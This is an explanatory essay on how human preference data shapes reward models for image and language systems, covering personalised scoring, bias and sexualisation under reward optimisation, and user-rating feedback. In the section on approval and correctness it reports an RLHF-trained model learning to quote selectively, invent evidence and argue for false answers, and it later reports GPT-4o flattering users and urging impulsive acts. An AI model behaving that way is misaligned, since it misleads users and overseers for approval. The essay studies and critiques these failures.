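A preference model that predicted every click correctly could still be a poor guide to the target, people's considered preferences. A click records which of two outputs one person picked, often within seconds, but not what other people would have picked, what the person failed to notice, or whether they were still happy with the choice a week later. Optimisation can widen the gap between clicks and considered preferences because it acts only on what the clicks recorded.

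### One score for many tastes

Suppose 60% of people always prefer vivid pictures and 40% always prefer muted ones. A preference model trained on their choices accurately learns to score vivid pictures higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the base model makes both kinds equally often, optimising the score with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a vivid picture by 58. About 98% of the output is then vivid, so the 40% who prefer muted pictures rarely get one.

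In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) studied how closely a score can match individual tastes. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, with about 15 people rating each image. They trained a predictor that uses the image, the prompt and information about the rater, including age, gender and past ratings.

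The personal predictor, using 15 of each person's ratings as a guide, ordered 66.3% of image pairs correctly for people who were not in its training data. HPSv3, which gives each image the same score for everyone, ordered 64.3% correctly, so average taste already explains much of what individuals like. The difference is clearer on pairs where two people disagree. A shared score can be right about only one of them, so its accuracy is 50%. The personal predictor reached 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people.

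The researchers then used the scores to improve images. A language model rewrote a prompt in 20 ways, and FLUX.2-dev made an image from each version. The highest-scoring one became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. Six people whose ratings had helped train the predictor made 7,650 blind comparisons of the results across 18 prompts. The table shows the ratings on the Elo scale and the win rates they imply against the unoptimised image.

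| Image optimised for | Rating (people) | Implied win rate against the unoptimised image |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Nothing (unoptimised) | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, a general image-quality score | 922 | 37% |

The most useful comparison is between the top two rows, because the same predictor produced both sets of images. Images tailored to the right person scored 27 points higher than images tailored to someone else, which corresponds to a 54% win rate. The effect is small but looks real, though six people are too few to establish how large it would be for the public.

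HPSv3's poor result is weaker evidence against averaging because HPSv3 was trained mostly on images from older generators, while the personal predictor was trained on images from the FLUX.2 family, which also made the test images. Still, optimising against HPSv3 produced images that people liked less than the originals, even though it was only two points less accurate than the personal predictor at predicting choices.

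More evidence that tastes differ consistently comes from the users of Pick-a-Pic. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, scored images on 50 visual dimensions and gave each of 631 users a personal set of weights:

r_u(x, y) = λ_u · s(x, y)

Here s(x, y) is the list of 50 scores, and λ_u is the list of weights that best explains user u's past choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. Personal weights predicted about 77% of each user's held-back choices, compared with about 70% for weights shared by everyone. Some of what looked like noise in Pick-a-Pic is therefore stable personal taste. The 77% may be somewhat high because the application kept the preferred image on screen for the next comparison, so the same image could appear in both the training and the test data unless the researchers kept such comparisons together.

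Bai and colleagues also used the personal scores to optimise the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5, given ten of each user's recorded choices, judged that the personalised image suited the user better than the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons, but the users never saw the images. PickScore, a general preference score, scored the personalised image higher in only 47.6% of cases, so if the gain is real, PickScore did not detect it.

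### Side effects that nobody chose

Optimizing an image for a preference score can also change features that were not specified in the prompt and that annotators were not asked about. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to the people pictured. They used ReNO, which adjusts only the starting noise, not the generator, to optimize images from three fast generators for one score at a time. As a control, they used a reward based only on the amount of fine detail in an image, which involves no training data.

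One experiment used prompts for full-body photos of men and women doing ordinary things, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. An automatic classifier flagged sexual or otherwise unsafe images before and after optimisation. PickScore caused the largest increase in flagged images of any score. The share of flagged images rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. The share of the visible person that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Sample images show the subjects losing clothes and taking up sexualised poses as the score rises.

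Another experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular group, then optimised that noise for each score. They classified the results by comparing each image's CLIP embedding with those of photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender. The middle column of the table averages the results for images that initially showed Asian, Black and Latino people.

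| Score optimised | Non-White images classified as White afterwards | Black images classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89% | 86% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 81% |
| Original CLIP | 36% | 33% |
| PickScore | 21% | 8% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 20% | 6% |
| Fine detail (control) | 20% | 10% |

Images that began as White almost always stayed White under HPSv2 and ImageReward. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the images of women so that the classifier labelled them as men.

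The scores show a matching bias. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race and gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average and Asian subjects lowest, even when the prompt was unflattering, such as "dishonest". In HPSv2's formula, a bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt is part of the general quality term. Other biases depended on the prompt. When it named an occupation, the scores tended to favour the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. This effect was weaker when the picture included a uniform or a workplace.

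No people judged these images, and the race classifier reduces a social category to visual similarity. The classifier is also a version of CLIP, so it may share errors with the scores it is used to check. ReNO applied each score at its own default strength, so the table doesn't compare them at equal strength. But classification errors can't easily explain why the classifier labelled 86% of the images of Black subjects as White after optimisation for HPSv2 and only 10% in the control.

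An earlier observation supports the finding on sexual content. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) used DRaFT to train two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and HPSv2. They noticed more sexual or otherwise unsafe images after training on PickScore, even from harmless prompts, but gave no counts. They connect this to PickScore's training data, which came from the Pick-a-Pic application, where many users typed sexual prompts. The HPSv2 project, by contrast, used ChatGPT to clean up its prompts before collecting choices.

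If that explanation is right, the clicks may have accurately recorded what those users wanted. Someone who asks for a nude probably picks the more explicit image. The error arises when the network learns to score bare skin higher in general, and so does this even when another user's prompt asks for a woman eating pizza.

Developers can fix such faults without abandoning human choices. PickScore sexualised the subjects the most but changed their race little, while HPSv2 changed their race the most, so neither fault is an inevitable result of learning from choices. The original CLIP's 36% also suggests that some of the bias was there before any preference training. A developer can clean the prompts, test the score on matched pictures of different people, or veto the reward when a check finds unrequested nudity. Cleaning the prompts doesn't solve everything, since HPSv2 changed race the most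 despite having cleaner prompts.

### Approval and correctness

People can also approve of an output because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. The best-known test of this comes from language models, where some answers are definitely right or wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to catch. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

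In one task, a 7-billion-parameter language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against either a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes or one built from human evaluations of such arguments. In the other task, a second model wrote programs. Students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. The students' verdicts matched this rule almost as well as they matched one another.

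The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
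|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the answers were barely more correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. The trained model had learned to quote selectively, invent supporting evidence and argue consistently for false conclusions. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

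Later work casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the 2026 blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that during training the language model saw only the first part of each passage, at most 482 tokens out of an average of about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the shortened text, so the language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models didn't see the passage at all and could respond only to how convincing an argument sounded.

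Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the text.

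Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that common training software often shortens inputs, and that hiding the passage imitates people who don't have time to check a long source. The evaluators in their study did have the passage, though only for three minutes.

The measured error rates are still valid, because real people did approve more of the wrong answers. The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces this result. It also supports the hopeful reply that a reward from a better-informed judge can make answers more correct. But Fluri, Chandna and Carroll didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become more convincing. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the code cut off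 about 30% of the problem descriptions.

Image annotators face similar limits. They may miss a sixth finger if they only glance at two pictures, and they can't know everything the user intended from the prompt alone.

### First reactions and later judgement

People sometimes approve of something they later regret, even when they notice everything relevant. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it far too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

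User ratings contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward. A thumbs-down helps identify replies that went wrong, but a thumbs-up shows only that a reply pleased someone when they read it, and flattery often does. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

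Human testing before the release didn't stop it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because tests with a sample of users came back positive. This matters for image generators too, because a blind vote between two pictures also records a first reaction. Such a vote can confirm that people prefer the higher-scoring picture at first, but not that they would still prefer it over time.

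OpenAI changed several things at once and the diagnosis is its own, so the size of the effect from the thumbs-up data is unknown. As a remedy, the company proposed giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to what people want but slower to measure and harder to trace to a single reply.

### The case for relying on choices

Other sources of reward may be no less arbitrary than recorded preferences. A developer who replaces votes with written rules chooses those rules according to their own taste. SRPO's raters marked images down for a glossy look that some users may like, and Z-Reward's annotators followed Alibaba's standards. A model judge has preferences from its own training, which are harder to inspect. Recorded choices at least come from the people whose preferences are at issue, and anyone can collect more.

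Human judgement also exposed most of the failures described here. Maerten and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of images and found that HPSv3 made images worse. In Wen and colleagues' passage task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. They therefore measured the gap between hurried and careful human judgement, which suggests improving the conditions under which people choose.

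Better questions can make recorded preferences more informative. Asking people to rate each image, or to say how much better one is, distinguishes strong preferences from near-ties, which a simple choice between two images does not. When Maerten and colleagues ignored pairs that a person had rated almost equally, their predictor's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. Asking about faithfulness and appearance separately, as the HPSv3++ project did, lets raters record a missing object even when the image is beautiful.

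Even ordinary choices may contain more information than a single score can express. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 550,000 pairs of text answers, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. They subtracted the embedding of each rejected answer from that of the chosen one, then found the main directions along which these differences vary. Each direction acts as a separate score, and a few choices from a new user are enough to set how much each score counts for that user.

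With a small reward model, a single overall score matched the label in 69.0% of test pairs about humour, while the best of the 100 leading directions matched it in 96.4%. For user-friendliness, the figures were 50.6% and 79.8%. Choosing the best direction on the test itself inflates the higher figures, but with just over 80 pairs per category, luck alone would produce a best score of only about 64%. The labels come from a benchmark, so these results don't show that real users would be happier with the reweighted scores.

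When qualities are scored separately, someone still has to decide how much each one counts. Personal weights let the user decide, but they don't solve the problem that people's first reactions can differ from their later judgments. The thumbs-up data that helped make GPT-4o so agreeable came from its own users. A model trained on a score that fits one person's clicks more closely could flatter that person more effectively, unless the score also reflects their later judgments.
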